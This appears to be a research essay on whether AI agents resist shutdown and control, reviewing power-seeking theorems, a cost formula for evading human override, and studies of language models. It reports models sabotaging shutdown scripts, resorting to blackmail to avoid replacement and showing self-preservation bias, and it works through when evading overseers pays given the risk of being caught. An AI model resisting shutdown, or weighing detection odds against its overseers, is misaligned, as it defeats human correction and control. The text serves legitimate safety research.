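The parcel robot shows instrumental option preservation, meaning that it keeps its options open only to get parcels sorted. Unlike an empowerment maximizer, it would have no reason to resist being sealed in a small room if the parcels were in there too. If it earned points for every sorted parcel, whoever did the sorting, it would also have no reason to resist being replaced by an equally good robot.

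### How many goals favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how often an agent would do best by avoiding shutdown, across all possible goals. Their agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on which state it is in. They call a state a 1-cycle if the agent can stay there indefinitely. Permanent shutdown is an absorbing state, meaning a 1-cycle that the agent cannot leave.

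Suppose a robot in a corridor must either press its own off-switch or go into the kitchen. From the kitchen it can move to the hall and back, and it can stay in either room for as long as it likes, but it can't return to the corridor. Off, kitchen and hall are then the three 1-cycles, or states the robot can stay in indefinitely. Say they give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, in some order. A patient robot, which maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time, ends up wherever the reward is 3. An impatient robot, which maximizes only its next reward, compares only "off" with the kitchen.

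| Off | Kitchen | Hall | Patient robot | Impatient robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stays on | Stays on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stays on | Stays on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stays on | Switches off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stays on | Stays on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switches off | Switches off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switches off | Switches off |

The patient robot stays on in four cases out of six, and the impatient robot stays on in three. If the patient robot could choose among 99 rooms, it would stay on in 99% of cases, because "off" would have the highest reward in only one case out of a hundred.

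Turner and colleagues' theorem covers much more complicated worlds. Any reward function's rewards can be reassigned among the states in different ways. For a patient agent, at least as many of these reassignments favour ending up outside a given 1-cycle as favour ending up in it. If the agent can reach at least two other 1-cycles, then for some reward functions strictly more reassignments favour ending up outside. The agent may still pass through a 1-cycle, as the robot does when it crosses the kitchen to reach the hall. But it can't leave an absorbing state such as shutdown, so a patient agent that does best elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether.

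"Most reward functions" therefore means most reassignments, counted equally. Counting them equally is an assumption, and it doesn't show which goals real machines will have. A designer who always gives "off" a reward of 3 will get one of the last two rows every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

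The agents in this theory don't value options for their own sake and sometimes give them up. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as, roughly, the reward it could collect from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. In one of their examples, the move that led to more power was optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions and a detour for the rest. An empowerment maximizer, by contrast, would take such a detour whenever it led to a higher empowerment score.

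The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a weaker result by asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that Gallow found a bias toward choices that leave more choices for later, but no better than even odds that the agent would promote its own survival. So even arguments that rely on random goals lead to different conclusions about whether such goals favour staying on.

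### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but their theorems do not prove this. A machine might resist shutdown to keep saving whales. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

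Thorstad also points out that agents seldom pursue something useful regardless of the harm it would do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that a machine cares so little about its effects on people that it would accept disempowering them to avoid being shut down.

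In another objection, he replaces the single "off" state with a place called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely among many harmless states inside. If the robot in the corridor could choose a Dreamland with four states, in which it counts sheep, goats, cows or pigs, it would have six places to stay, four of them in Dreamland. By the same counting as before, a patient robot would end up in Dreamland in two thirds of cases.

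If that conclusion is right, designers can remove most of the danger by giving machines more animals to count. If it is absurd, because any sensible agent would value the four states much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the counting argument for avoiding shutdown is no longer convincing either. This is a good objection to counting states, but it doesn't affect the parcel robot, because the robot can't sort parcels in Dreamland, however many animals it can count there.

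Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. He expects much the same of a reasonably well-trained advanced AI. This objection is less secure than the rest of his case because it assumes that training will instil decent values about as reliably as a human upbringing does.

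### Human override as a cost

Clark's argument doesn't depend on counting goals. It starts with an agent that has one unfinished goal, and with people who may override it before it is done. Let *X* be what the agent would achieve without any override, *v* the chance of an override and *L* the average loss if one happens. Then

expected achievement = *X* − *v* × *L*.

Suppose the parcel robot has 60 parcels left and a 20% chance of an interruption that would reduce its total by 30 on average. Its expected total is 60 − 0.2 × 30 = 54. Halving the chance of an interruption would raise that total by three parcels, to 57. A robot that paints fences would face the same kind of loss.

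The argument holds only if the agent treats its goal as settled, by which Clark means that it does not expect being overruled to correct any mistakes. If the robot expected its overseers to save ten parcels by catching its mistakes, it would do better with them. The goal must also require the agent to keep running, so the argument does not apply to tasks that the agent can hand to another machine.

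A reason to prefer fewer overrides isn't yet a reason to do anything about them. Clark compares each way of reducing them with simply complying, which gains nothing and costs nothing. Leaving aside any resources that the agent would lose in the process,

net gain = *q* × *r* − *c* − *p* × (*d*′ − *d*).

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt works, *r* is what the agent recovers if it does, *c* is what the agent gives up by trying, and *p* is the chance of getting caught. The expected loss from overrides is *d* now and *d*′ after getting caught.

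The parcel robot's *d* is 6. Suppose resisting would lose it half a parcel and give it an even chance of recovering three, but it would lose all 60 if its overseers caught it. With a 50% chance of getting caught, its net gain from resisting is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × (60 − 6) = −26 parcels, so it complies. With a 1% chance, the gain is 0.46 parcels, so it resists. The robot's goal and its reason to dislike interruptions are the same in both cases, and only the chance of getting caught changes its decision.

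Clark argues that good intentions don't remove this incentive. A machine whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by killing everyone, but it could influence the few people able to override it, or make itself indispensable to them. Clark puts the staff of the frontier laboratories and their regulators at around 20,000, out of 8.1 billion people. If the machine's goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, the harm of manipulating so few people would barely change the total.

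Thorstad and Clark reach different conclusions but share some reasoning. Clark accepts that a direction without a size yields "an incentive, not a prediction", and Thorstad similarly objects to arguments that move straight from usefulness to catastrophe. They disagree about how reassuring benign values are. Thorstad thinks that a machine with a decent grasp of morality would refuse to disempower people. Clark thinks that such a machine might still disempower them gently, leaving them with a formal right of override that they never use.

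Whether Clark or Thorstad is right depends partly on whether advanced systems will treat their goals as settled. Clark admits that nobody knows how common such systems are. A machine that understood morality well enough to satisfy Thorstad might also expect its overseers to catch some of its errors, in which case Clark's argument would not apply to it.

### Language models and the unfinished maths problems

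Researchers have tested whether language models avoid shutdown when it would stop them from finishing a task. The largest study is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who posted *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* in 2025 and published it in 2026. They ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In each trial, a model worked through simple maths problems in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

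The models differed greatly. Several, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. Even when explicitly instructed to allow it, they interfered in up to 97% of trials.

Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This is surprising, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority. Models also resisted shutdown more when the prompt evoked self-preservation by stating that they would never run again.

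The parcel robot would also behave as in that last result, because it could never finish its task if it never ran again but might if it restarted tomorrow. So although the result looks like evidence of a wish to survive, a machine could behave this way without one.

### Unclear instructions

Palisade's models had conflicting instructions, since they couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind investigated whether this conflict explained the behaviour. They read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro produced during the task. The model often treated the situation as a puzzle, and its reasoning raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real test.

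They then changed the instructions. When they stated clearly in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. In another version, they asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, and the models complied perfectly.

The second change is especially informative because it removes the conflict without making shutdown any less final. An agent with a strong preference for staying on would still have something to lose after the last problem, but the parcel robot would not. The models behaved like the parcel robot, though Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that the models may still have had a weaker preference for staying on, which the instruction to shut down outweighed.

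In the comments on their post, one reader doubted that the original instructions were so unclear, arguing that someone taking a maths quiz who has been told to let anyone take their pen wouldn't normally hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking the next key will end the game early may well assume the announcement is part of the game.

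The Palisade researchers found that some of the models they tested still resisted shutdown when it was given explicit priority. But they agree that much of the behaviour comes from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive. The remaining disagreement is mostly over how worrying this is. Some readers of the DeepMind post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, and that nobody can write an exception into the prompt for every harmful shortcut. Nanda argues that a model which drops the behaviour when told to is much safer than one with a lasting goal of its own.

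### Habits from training

A model may also interfere with shutdown because training has rewarded it for getting past obstacles. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, where a solution earns reward and stopping early does not. A model could learn from this to keep going whatever gets in the way, without calculating what it would lose by being shut down.

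The evidence that models resist shutdown in order to finish a task is indirect and mixed. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown (cited in Davaripour, 2026, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*). But the models were answering questionnaires, and a model can express a preference without acting on it.

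A newer comparison points the other way. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-30B that share a base model. The version with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning showed less than half as much bias against its own replacement (33.2% versus 76.6%). That version also reasoned at length before answering, which may account for the difference. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards for stopping on request, and give them all the same shutdown task.

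### Self-preservation without an unfinished task

If models resist only in order to finish something, they should stop resisting when they have nothing to finish. In its research on agentic misalignment, Anthropic put models in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and found resistance that an unfinished task can't easily explain. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and when the company's messages said that the new system had the same priorities.

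Some models explained that they distrusted the claim about the new system, some argued that their removal would hurt the company, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup all contributed to the behavior.

Migliarini and colleagues used a more controlled test. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios, each comparing the benchmark scores of a working AI system with those of a slightly better candidate to replace it. Each model judged the same scores once as the working system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the working system in the first role and replacing it in the second, because a recommendation based only on the scores would be the same in both roles.

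Thirteen of the 23 models did it in more than 40% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. In their first role, the models often cited switching costs that they dismissed in their second. But the prompt assigned each model the identity of one system, so the model may have argued for that system because it was playing a role.

Migliarini and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt for the two versions of Qwen3-30B, with these results:

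| Added wording | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility over your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Both versions objected less when the successor was a modified copy of themselves. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in identity. But the reasoning version's rate without any added wording had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, so a drop of 16.5 points is weak evidence.

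A low score doesn't always reflect good judgment either. In a test with real model names and published benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with worse results. It may have been deferring to the other system, whichever it was.

These rates are also a poor guide to the models released in late 2026. The rate rose from 20.3% for GPT-5.1 to 61.3% for its immediate successor, GPT-5.2, so estimating it for later models requires testing them.

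Davaripour tested a more recent but very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by asking it to choose between accepting a described shutdown and leaving the process running. Nudging the model's internal activity toward accepting shutdown changed its answer in only two of 96 new scenarios, and each change occurred in only one of the two orders in which the answers were listed. Both scenarios concerned the model's own shutdown rather than another program's, but two cases are too few to establish that the model prefers its own survival. Davaripour also warns that such answers do not show a motive.

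### What reactance or option-loss aversion would look like

None of these experiments was designed to test for reactance or option-loss aversion, but some of their results are relevant to both. If models responded to forceful messages as people do, a firmer order to accept shutdown should make them resist more. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests, firmer orders made them resist less. Ordering Qwen to accept replacement also cut its bias by 44.5 points in one version and 30 in the other. These results count against a simple boomerang effect, but they don't rule out reactance, because the firmer orders were also clearer, and the added clarity could have hidden a small effect of the tone.

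A better test would keep the meaning fixed and change only the tone, such as by comparing "please allow the shutdown" with "you must allow the shutdown". Reactance also requires the agent to believe it has a freedom. Researchers could tell one group of models that they may decide when to stop, withdraw that permission later, and compare them with models that never had it. More resistance in the first group would suggest reactance, if both groups had the same task left to finish and equally clear final instructions.

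A model with option-loss aversion would give up more to stay on than staying on is worth. Suppose a model has finished its task and can restart at any time without penalty, much like the players who could restore a vanished door. It would then lose nothing by being shut down. If it still gave up points from a later task to prevent the shutdown, neither an unfinished goal nor a plain desire for flexibility would explain why.

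The role-swapping experiment comes closest to such a test. The working system stands to lose the place that the candidate stands to gain. An agent without a reference point should favour itself equally in both roles, while one that dislikes losses should be more biased as the working system. Migliarini and colleagues also had each model judge the same scores as a neutral outsider. The results fit the pattern that loss aversion would produce. Models generally made the same decisions as the candidate and as the outsider, but the most biased models often decided differently as the working system.

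This doesn't hold in every case. When the candidate was only slightly better, gpt-oss-20b mostly favored the working system as a neutral judge, so the candidate departed from the neutral view. The models also gave up nothing by recommending one system over another, whereas option-loss aversion concerns what an agent will give up to keep its options open.

One study, *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026), does use the word "reactance" for language models, but it is not about shutdown. It examined whether models change their answers because of new evidence or because someone pushes them. Guo and Cui wrote 36 scenarios, such as a decision about whether a patient should receive antibiotics. In some versions, a person with a stake in the outcome pressed for one conclusion without adding relevant facts. In the control version, the same person appeared but favoured neither side.

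When Llama 3.1 8B stated a probability from 0 to 100, the pressure moved its answer an average of 8.6 points away from the conclusion the person wanted (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 13.8). This resembles the result of Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, in which women moved away from the side they were ordered to defend.

But the same pressure had no clear effect when the model had to choose between supporting and opposing the claim, or when it recommended an action. The model was also inconsistent, making the same choice three times in a row in only 48.6% of cases, compared with 97.9% for Qwen3-8B. Pressure did not clearly raise or lower Qwen's stated probabilities.

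Guo and Cui also told models not to give in to pressure. With this instruction, Gemma 3 12B followed the pressure less, but its stated probabilities moved more in total because some now shifted in the opposite direction. Guo and Cui use "reactance" only to describe this movement, without suggesting that the model has a freedom to restore. Gemma may have overcorrected in response to the instruction.

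## Whether people or empowerment-driven agents resist control as such

When Anna objects to a locked door, she may mind the lock, the guard who turned it, or both. Changing one thing about the situation at a time can help to separate these. Suppose that

- a storm jams the door instead of the guard locking it,
- the guard locks the door, but another door leads to the same garden,
- the guard locks the door, but Anna can unlock it from inside whenever she likes, at no cost,
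- the guard has the key and watches her, but never locks the door, or
- Anna locks the door herself and gives up the key.

If Anna resisted only control, she would not mind the storm or a lock she had chosen herself. She would still object to the guard if he left a second door open or merely held the key. The inside latch would satisfy her, because the guard would no longer decide whether she gets out. Someone who minded only lost options would react the opposite way in every case except the latch, which would satisfy her too. A person who still objects when there is a latch must dislike the loss itself.

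### A specific freedom or a general need

Psychologists disagree about what people in a state of reactance want. Brehm's theory applies only to the extent that people feel free to choose something, so it doesn't require a general desire for freedom. Yet *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) describes the same theory as assuming an innate desire for autonomy and independence.

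Brehm's later work gives some support to this broader reading. According to Schumpe and Leander, Sharon and Jack Brehm noted in 1981 that people want to protect their freedom to choose, rather than the specific freedoms they might exercise. Schumpe and Leander treat reactance as a means to an end. They arrange a person's goals in a hierarchy, with particular behaviours at the bottom and needs such as autonomy and personal control often at the top. If they are right, Anna fights for the door because going out serves a higher goal, and she should calm down if she can meet that goal another way.

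Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, alongside feeling competent and connected to other people. By autonomy they mean that people endorse what they are doing, not that they are independent. A nurse who follows a protocol she believes in acts autonomously, even though her hospital could discipline her for ignoring it. So a need for autonomy does not have to be a need to be free of other people's power. Someone kept in a room by a guard could satisfy it if they agreed with the guard's reasons.

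Schumpe and Leander also explain the appeal of forbidden things in a way that doesn't require a controller. They assume that a behaviour has a limited amount of mental association, shared among the goals it affects. A behaviour seems less useful for each goal if it serves two, but more useful for the goal it serves if it also harms another. Drinking at a party harms a teenager's goal of obeying her parents, so it looks like a better way of having fun. A health warning could have the same effect as a parental ban, because both link the behaviour to a harm. In a pilot study by Schumpe, pointing out the harm in a behaviour made loosely committed people less willing to engage in it and strongly committed people more willing. If this explanation is correct, a forbidden option's increased appeal is poor evidence that people resent whoever forbade it.

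### What can replace a lost freedom

Offering people a substitute for a restricted freedom can help show whether they are defending that freedom for what it provides or defending autonomy in general. In the first case, only a substitute with the same use should reduce reactance. In the second, an unrelated chance to exercise autonomy should also reduce it.

Several experiments show that people resist a restriction less when they have substitutes that serve the same purpose. In Shen (2015), people who read a threatening message about skin cancer felt less reactance if it offered both sunscreen and protective clothing than if it offered only one. In an older experiment by Heilman and Garner, described in *Don't Tread on Me*, people with only one way to comply with a demand were more willing to comply for a promised reward than under a threat of punishment. The difference shrank when they could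 choose among four ways. They still had to comply, so choosing how seems to have reduced their resistance.

In another experiment, some environmental activists watched a video of a violent group blocking the road to a construction site, and others also watched a video of peaceful demonstrations and negotiations. Those who saw the peaceful alternative liked the violent group less and were less inclined to join it, apparently because violence now seemed less useful. But the experimenters did not take any freedom away or measure reactance. The result shows that people drop one means when they see a better one, as they would with almost any goal.

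The best evidence for a general need comes from the reactance decoy, in which people who vented on one object were then less resistant to an advertisement for a different product. Warning people in advance that the messages were meant to persuade them made them more reactant toward the decoy, but also more willing to buy the later product. A theory limited to specific freedoms has trouble explaining these results, because giving an opinion about one product doesn't restore a freedom concerning another. Schumpe and Leander infer that the decoy satisfied a need for autonomy, but they acknowledge that the experiments didn't measure whether people felt they had reasserted themselves, and people may simply have used up their anger.

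Research on American gun owners suggests the same thing. Owners gave more support to broad rights to carry and use guns after failing a mental task unrelated to guns. They may have been making up for lost control in one part of life by claiming it in another. Failure might also have made them feel vulnerable and so want a weapon more.

None of this shows that a substitute removes reactance completely. If Anna is still a little annoyed at the guard even though a second door leads to the same garden, she may resent his power, or the second door may be further away.

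### Whether it matters who is behind the restriction

People can show reactance even when nobody imposed the restriction, as the toddlers did when a barrier stood between them and a toy. Losing an option also matters when everyone faces the same controller. Under the phosphate ban that Mazis studied, shoppers who lost their usual brand reacted more strongly than those who did not.

But the reaction may be stronger when there is a controller. In *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015) asked 57 students in Salzburg to imagine phoning about a flat near the university. In one version, the landlord learned that the caller was a student, refused and hung up. In another, he also refused, but apologized and explained that he had had bad experiences with student tenants. In the control version, the caller got the flat. Students then rated their reactance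 and anger from 1 to 5 while sensors recorded their heart rate.

| Version | Reactance | Anger | Average rise in heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused without a reason | 3.84 | 3.35 | 3.72 |
| Refused with a reason | 3.78 | 3.19 | 2.56 |
| Got the flat | 2.19 | 2.00 | 0.90 |

The landlord's reason made no significant difference to what students reported, but it affected when their heart rate rose. Students refused without a reason showed a raised heart rate while they were still reading, whereas in those who read his reason it rose mainly afterwards, as they answered the questions. Sittenthaler and colleagues suggest that people have to think a justification through before they become agitated.

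If people objected only to unfair treatment, the landlord's apology should have helped more than it did. But with about 19 students per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and some students may not have thought it fair to blame them for other tenants' behaviour. The study also had no version in which the caller lost the flat through nobody's decision, for instance because a pipe had burst, so it can't show how much of the anger was about the landlord and how much was about losing the flat.

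Giving reasons did reduce resistance in a larger experiment with a machine. Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023), in *Don't touch that dial*, had 500 Americans set up an imaginary smart thermostat and read a notice that it was changing the temperature. The notice's wording ranged from "might" to "must", and the new setting was either within the person's usual range or two degrees colder than the lowest temperature they liked. Some notices also gave the current weather. Commanding language, unwelcome temperatures and leaving out the weather all increased reactance. When the temperature was unwelcome, people who saw the weather were less reactant and more willing to accept the change. The thermostat had the same power over the heating in both cases, so people were reacting to how it used that power, although they were only imagining the cold.

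Other experiments varied how much the source seemed like a person. Heatherly and colleagues cite work by Ghazali and colleagues (2018) in which forceful advice aroused more reactance when it came from a robot, and more still when the robot moved its head, changed its expression and varied its tone of voice. The robot could not make anybody obey, so people here seem to mind social pressure, which is different from being in somebody's power.

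Resistance also depends on whether people think someone is trying to influence them. In a 1962 experiment by Walster and Festinger, smokers listened to someone playing down the link between smoking and lung cancer. They agreed more when they believed the speaker didn't know they were listening, and so couldn't be trying to influence them. *Don't Tread on Me* also reports that people are more likely to find a message threatening if its source has power over them, and less likely if the source is similar to them.

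Anna could be angrier at the guard than at the storm without minding his power at all. The storm has passed, but a guard who locks one door may lock others. Suppose this door is worth two euros to her, as are two more that she thinks he will lock with probability 0.3 each. The storm costs her 2 euros, while the guard costs her

2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.20 euros.

The extra 1.20 euros is still a loss of options. Heatherly and colleagues report Brehm's view that reactance is unlikely when people know that a restriction is temporary and exceptional. To isolate the effect of the controller, an experiment would therefore have to match both the loss people suffer now and the losses they expect later. The studies of landlords, thermostats and robots did not do this.

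### Doing less for a controlling boss

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied control in a game played for real money. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could pass any number of them to another player, the principal, who received two points for each. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum transfer. Agents stated in advance how much they would pass with and without the minimum.

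A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free to do so and exactly the minimum otherwise, so the principal gains by imposing a minimum on such agents. But many agents gave generously when left free and gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the possible minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 points if the principal left them free and 17.5 if the principal imposed it. Most of those who gave less said that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy. Agents gave more when the rules of the game set the same minimum, leaving the principal no choice, than when the principal imposed it.

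This comes close to comparing a restriction imposed by a person with one imposed by circumstances. The minimum removed the same options in both cases, but agents responded worse when another person had imposed it.

The effect is less dependable than the original results suggest. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They also found hidden costs of control, but these were mostly small and usually did not outweigh what the principal gained by forcing selfish agents to give something. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found lower costs when the minimum was not aimed at one particular agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned.

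Psychologists usually explain resistance to control by a wish for autonomy, while economists often prefer reciprocity, the habit of repaying kindness and unkindness in kind. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini compared a minimum imposed by the principal with one imposed by a third person who earned nothing from the agent's work. Agents who want autonomy should resent both, but those retaliating against the principal have less reason to work badly when someone else imposed the minimum. Burdin and colleagues also draw attention to positive reciprocity, in which an agent does more for a principal who could have imposed control and didn't.

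Another difficulty is that an agent who responds to control by cutting her effort can earn more by doing so. In a later game, played online and in a laboratory for *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, the agent chooses an effort level from 1 to 10, and the principal can rule out level 1, or levels 1 and 2. At level 7, both players earn 75. An agent who would have chosen 7 anyway loses no option she would have used when the principal sets a minimum of 3. If she responds by dropping to 3, the principal's earnings fall from 75 to 29, and her own rise from 75 to 96.

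So the agent earns money by "resisting", that is, by cutting her effort. She may do this because she resents the minimum, or because she takes it as permission to do only what the principal asks. Players in the door game gave up earnings to keep options open, but an agent who cuts her effort loses only her good opinion of herself. Games like this show that control can reduce goodwill, but they are much weaker evidence that people would make a sacrifice to escape control. Experiments that tested whether people would pay for independence from others had conflicting results.

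### Watchers, latches and self-imposed limits

In most experiments on control, someone restricts the participants or tries to influence them. Fewer experiments test the effect of merely being watched. *Don't Tread on Me* cites a 2012 study by Graupmann and colleagues as showing that the presence of an outsider, such as a police officer, can make people feel threatened immediately. Enzle and Anderson (1993), in *Surveillant Intentions and Intrinsic Motivation*, found that people lost interest in a task when they thought an observer was checking up on them, but not when they thought the observer was just curious. Both observers could see the same things, so the difference came from the purpose people attributed to them.

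People do not always mind when someone has power over them but does not use it. The polite note in Sensenig and Brehm's experiment provoked no backlash on average. Agents who work harder for a principal who refrains from control even seem grateful. But by the time they choose their effort, that principal can no longer impose a minimum, whereas Anna's guard still has his key.

The door game had no controller, so its free-restoration version points to a dislike of loss rather than of control. The nearest equivalent with a controller is a reminder that people may refuse. *Don't Tread on Me* reports that adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request can make people more willing to agree and less reactant. Such reminders can fail if they are too short, or backfire if the message was already gentle, perhaps because they draw attention to pressure that people hadn't noticed.

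People also limit themselves. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, let MIT students set their own binding deadlines for three papers. Choosing the last day of the course for all three would have kept every option open without penalty, but most students chose earlier dates despite the penalty for missing them. Someone who strongly disliked losing options would not do this.

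*Don't Tread on Me* cites two experiments from the 1970s in which people reacted against their own decisions or public commitments. Fransen and colleagues include the freedom not to commit oneself among the freedoms people defend. Someone who locks a door might therefore regret it immediately, and she would then be reacting against a restriction she alone imposed.

### The same five changes in the formula

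Under the formula, each of the five changes matters to an agent that maximizes empowerment only if it alters *p*(*s*|*a*), the probability that the agent will sense *s* after taking action *a*.

An empowerment-driven agent loses the same number of bits whether a guard locks the door or a storm jams it, as long as the door is equally likely to stay shut. If anything, the agent should prefer the guard, because it may be able to influence him, whereas people often mind a restriction more when a person imposes it. For example, if a storm sealed the robot in the four-tile room, the robot would score log₂ 4 = 2 bits over a horizon of three steps. If a guard sealed the room but would open the door when the robot spent one step asking, the robot would also have time to reach two tiles of the corridor outside. It could then reach six tiles and would score log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

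For an empowerment-driven agent, a second door to the same garden makes up for the loss of the first if the agent can still get everywhere just as quickly. The substitute doesn't need to serve the same purpose. If the guard closes off eight tiles of garden and opens eight tiles of cellar, the agent's empowerment score stays the same, but Anna, who wanted fresh air, would not be satisfied.

A way back that takes no extra steps also leaves the score unchanged. If unlocking the door takes a step, the score may fall, as it does in a one-step pause.

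A watcher who will certainly never interfere does not reduce an agent's empowerment, and a small risk of interference reduces it only slightly. If the overseer with the valve vetoed one attempt in a thousand, the robot would lose less than a hundredth of a bit of empowerment.

Finally, the formula gives the same score no matter who imposed a limit. The robot scores 2 bits in the sealed four-tile room whether it or an overseer sealed the room. It would therefore avoid sealing itself in unless the alternative was worse, such as spreading lava. Likewise, an empowerment maximizer with three papers to write would set every deadline on the last day, because earlier deadlines would reduce its options.

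### The doorkeeper

Philip Pettit's *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) builds on Isaiah Berlin's comparison of a person's options to doors. Thomas Hobbes had held, in effect, that people are free if the door they want to use is open. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like the cell. He argued that freedom requires the other doors to be open as well.

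Pettit turns the same kind of argument against Berlin. If freedom requires only open doors, a prisoner could become free by charming the guard into opening them. Pettit finds this as absurd as becoming free by learning to like the cell. He concludes that free people must have open doors and no doorkeeper who could close them at will, so he counts the slave of a kind master as unfree.

Empowerment meets Berlin's standard because an agent can't raise its score by changing its preferences, but it fails Pettit's because the agent can do so by charming the guard, as in the example of the robot that asks to be let out.

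Some philosophers would say the formula is right. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that a master's power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely or rules out combinations such as insulting the master and then leaving unharmed. On their view, a guard who would never use his key, whatever Anna did, does not make her less free. Their disagreement with Pettit is about what freedom is, which no experiment can settle, but experiments could test whether people resist in the way Pettit's account would justify.

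The missing quantity can be measured by calculating the guard's empowerment instead of Anna's. If he has the key, he can make the door open or stay shut when she tries it. These two possible outcomes give him 1 bit of empowerment, even if he never uses the key, compared with 0 bits if he has no key. Anna's own empowerment is the same in both cases if she is certain that he will never lock her in. An agent designed to keep other agents' empowerment over it low would object to the idle key but not to the storm, and would stop objecting if the guard threw the key away. That would be resistance to control as such, which is not part of the objective of an agent that maximizes only its own empowerment.

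### How far each of them resists control

| Change | An agent that resists only control | People | An empowerment maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm instead of a guard | Would not resist | Can still react, though often less than to a person | Loses the same score |
| A substitute | Would still resist | React less, but may not stop | Loses nothing if it can reach as many outcomes |
| A free way back | Would not resist | Still work to prevent a loss, in a game without a controller | Loses nothing |
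| A watcher who never interferes | Would resist | Mixed evidence, which depends on the watcher's apparent purpose | Loses nothing |
| A self-imposed limit | Would not resist | Often choose one, but sometimes react against it | Loses the same score |

An empowerment maximizer resists losing outcomes it could reach, not control as such. It would still oppose many real overseers, because shutting an agent down, confining it or overruling it can each put outcomes out of its reach. But it would have no reason to oppose an overseer who left all of them within reach, however much power that overseer had over it.

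People care about losing options, and also about who is restricting them and why. They react to barriers, unavailable detergents and vanishing doors even when there is no one to blame. But most of the evidence that they care who restricts them and why is about how the controller behaves, specifically rudeness, distrust or pressure. A person could hate all three and still accept being in someone else's power.

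A guard who holds a key but never uses it would be the decisive test of whether people resist control as such, but this case is hard to test. Guaranteeing that the guard can't use his key takes away his power, while leaving him free to use it gives participants some reason to worry about being locked in.

Experimenters could get around this by varying the risk. They could tell participants that guards like theirs lock the door in 10%, 1% or 0.1% of cases, and ask what they would pay to have the key destroyed. Payments should shrink toward zero with the risk if people mind only the risk, but level off above zero if they also mind the guard's power. Because people tend to overweight small risks, a second group would need to face a machine that jams the door equally often. If payments levelled off at one euro for the guard and 40 cents for the machine, the 60-cent difference would be what people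 pay to escape control as such.

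## Getting an option-valuing agent to accept shutdown

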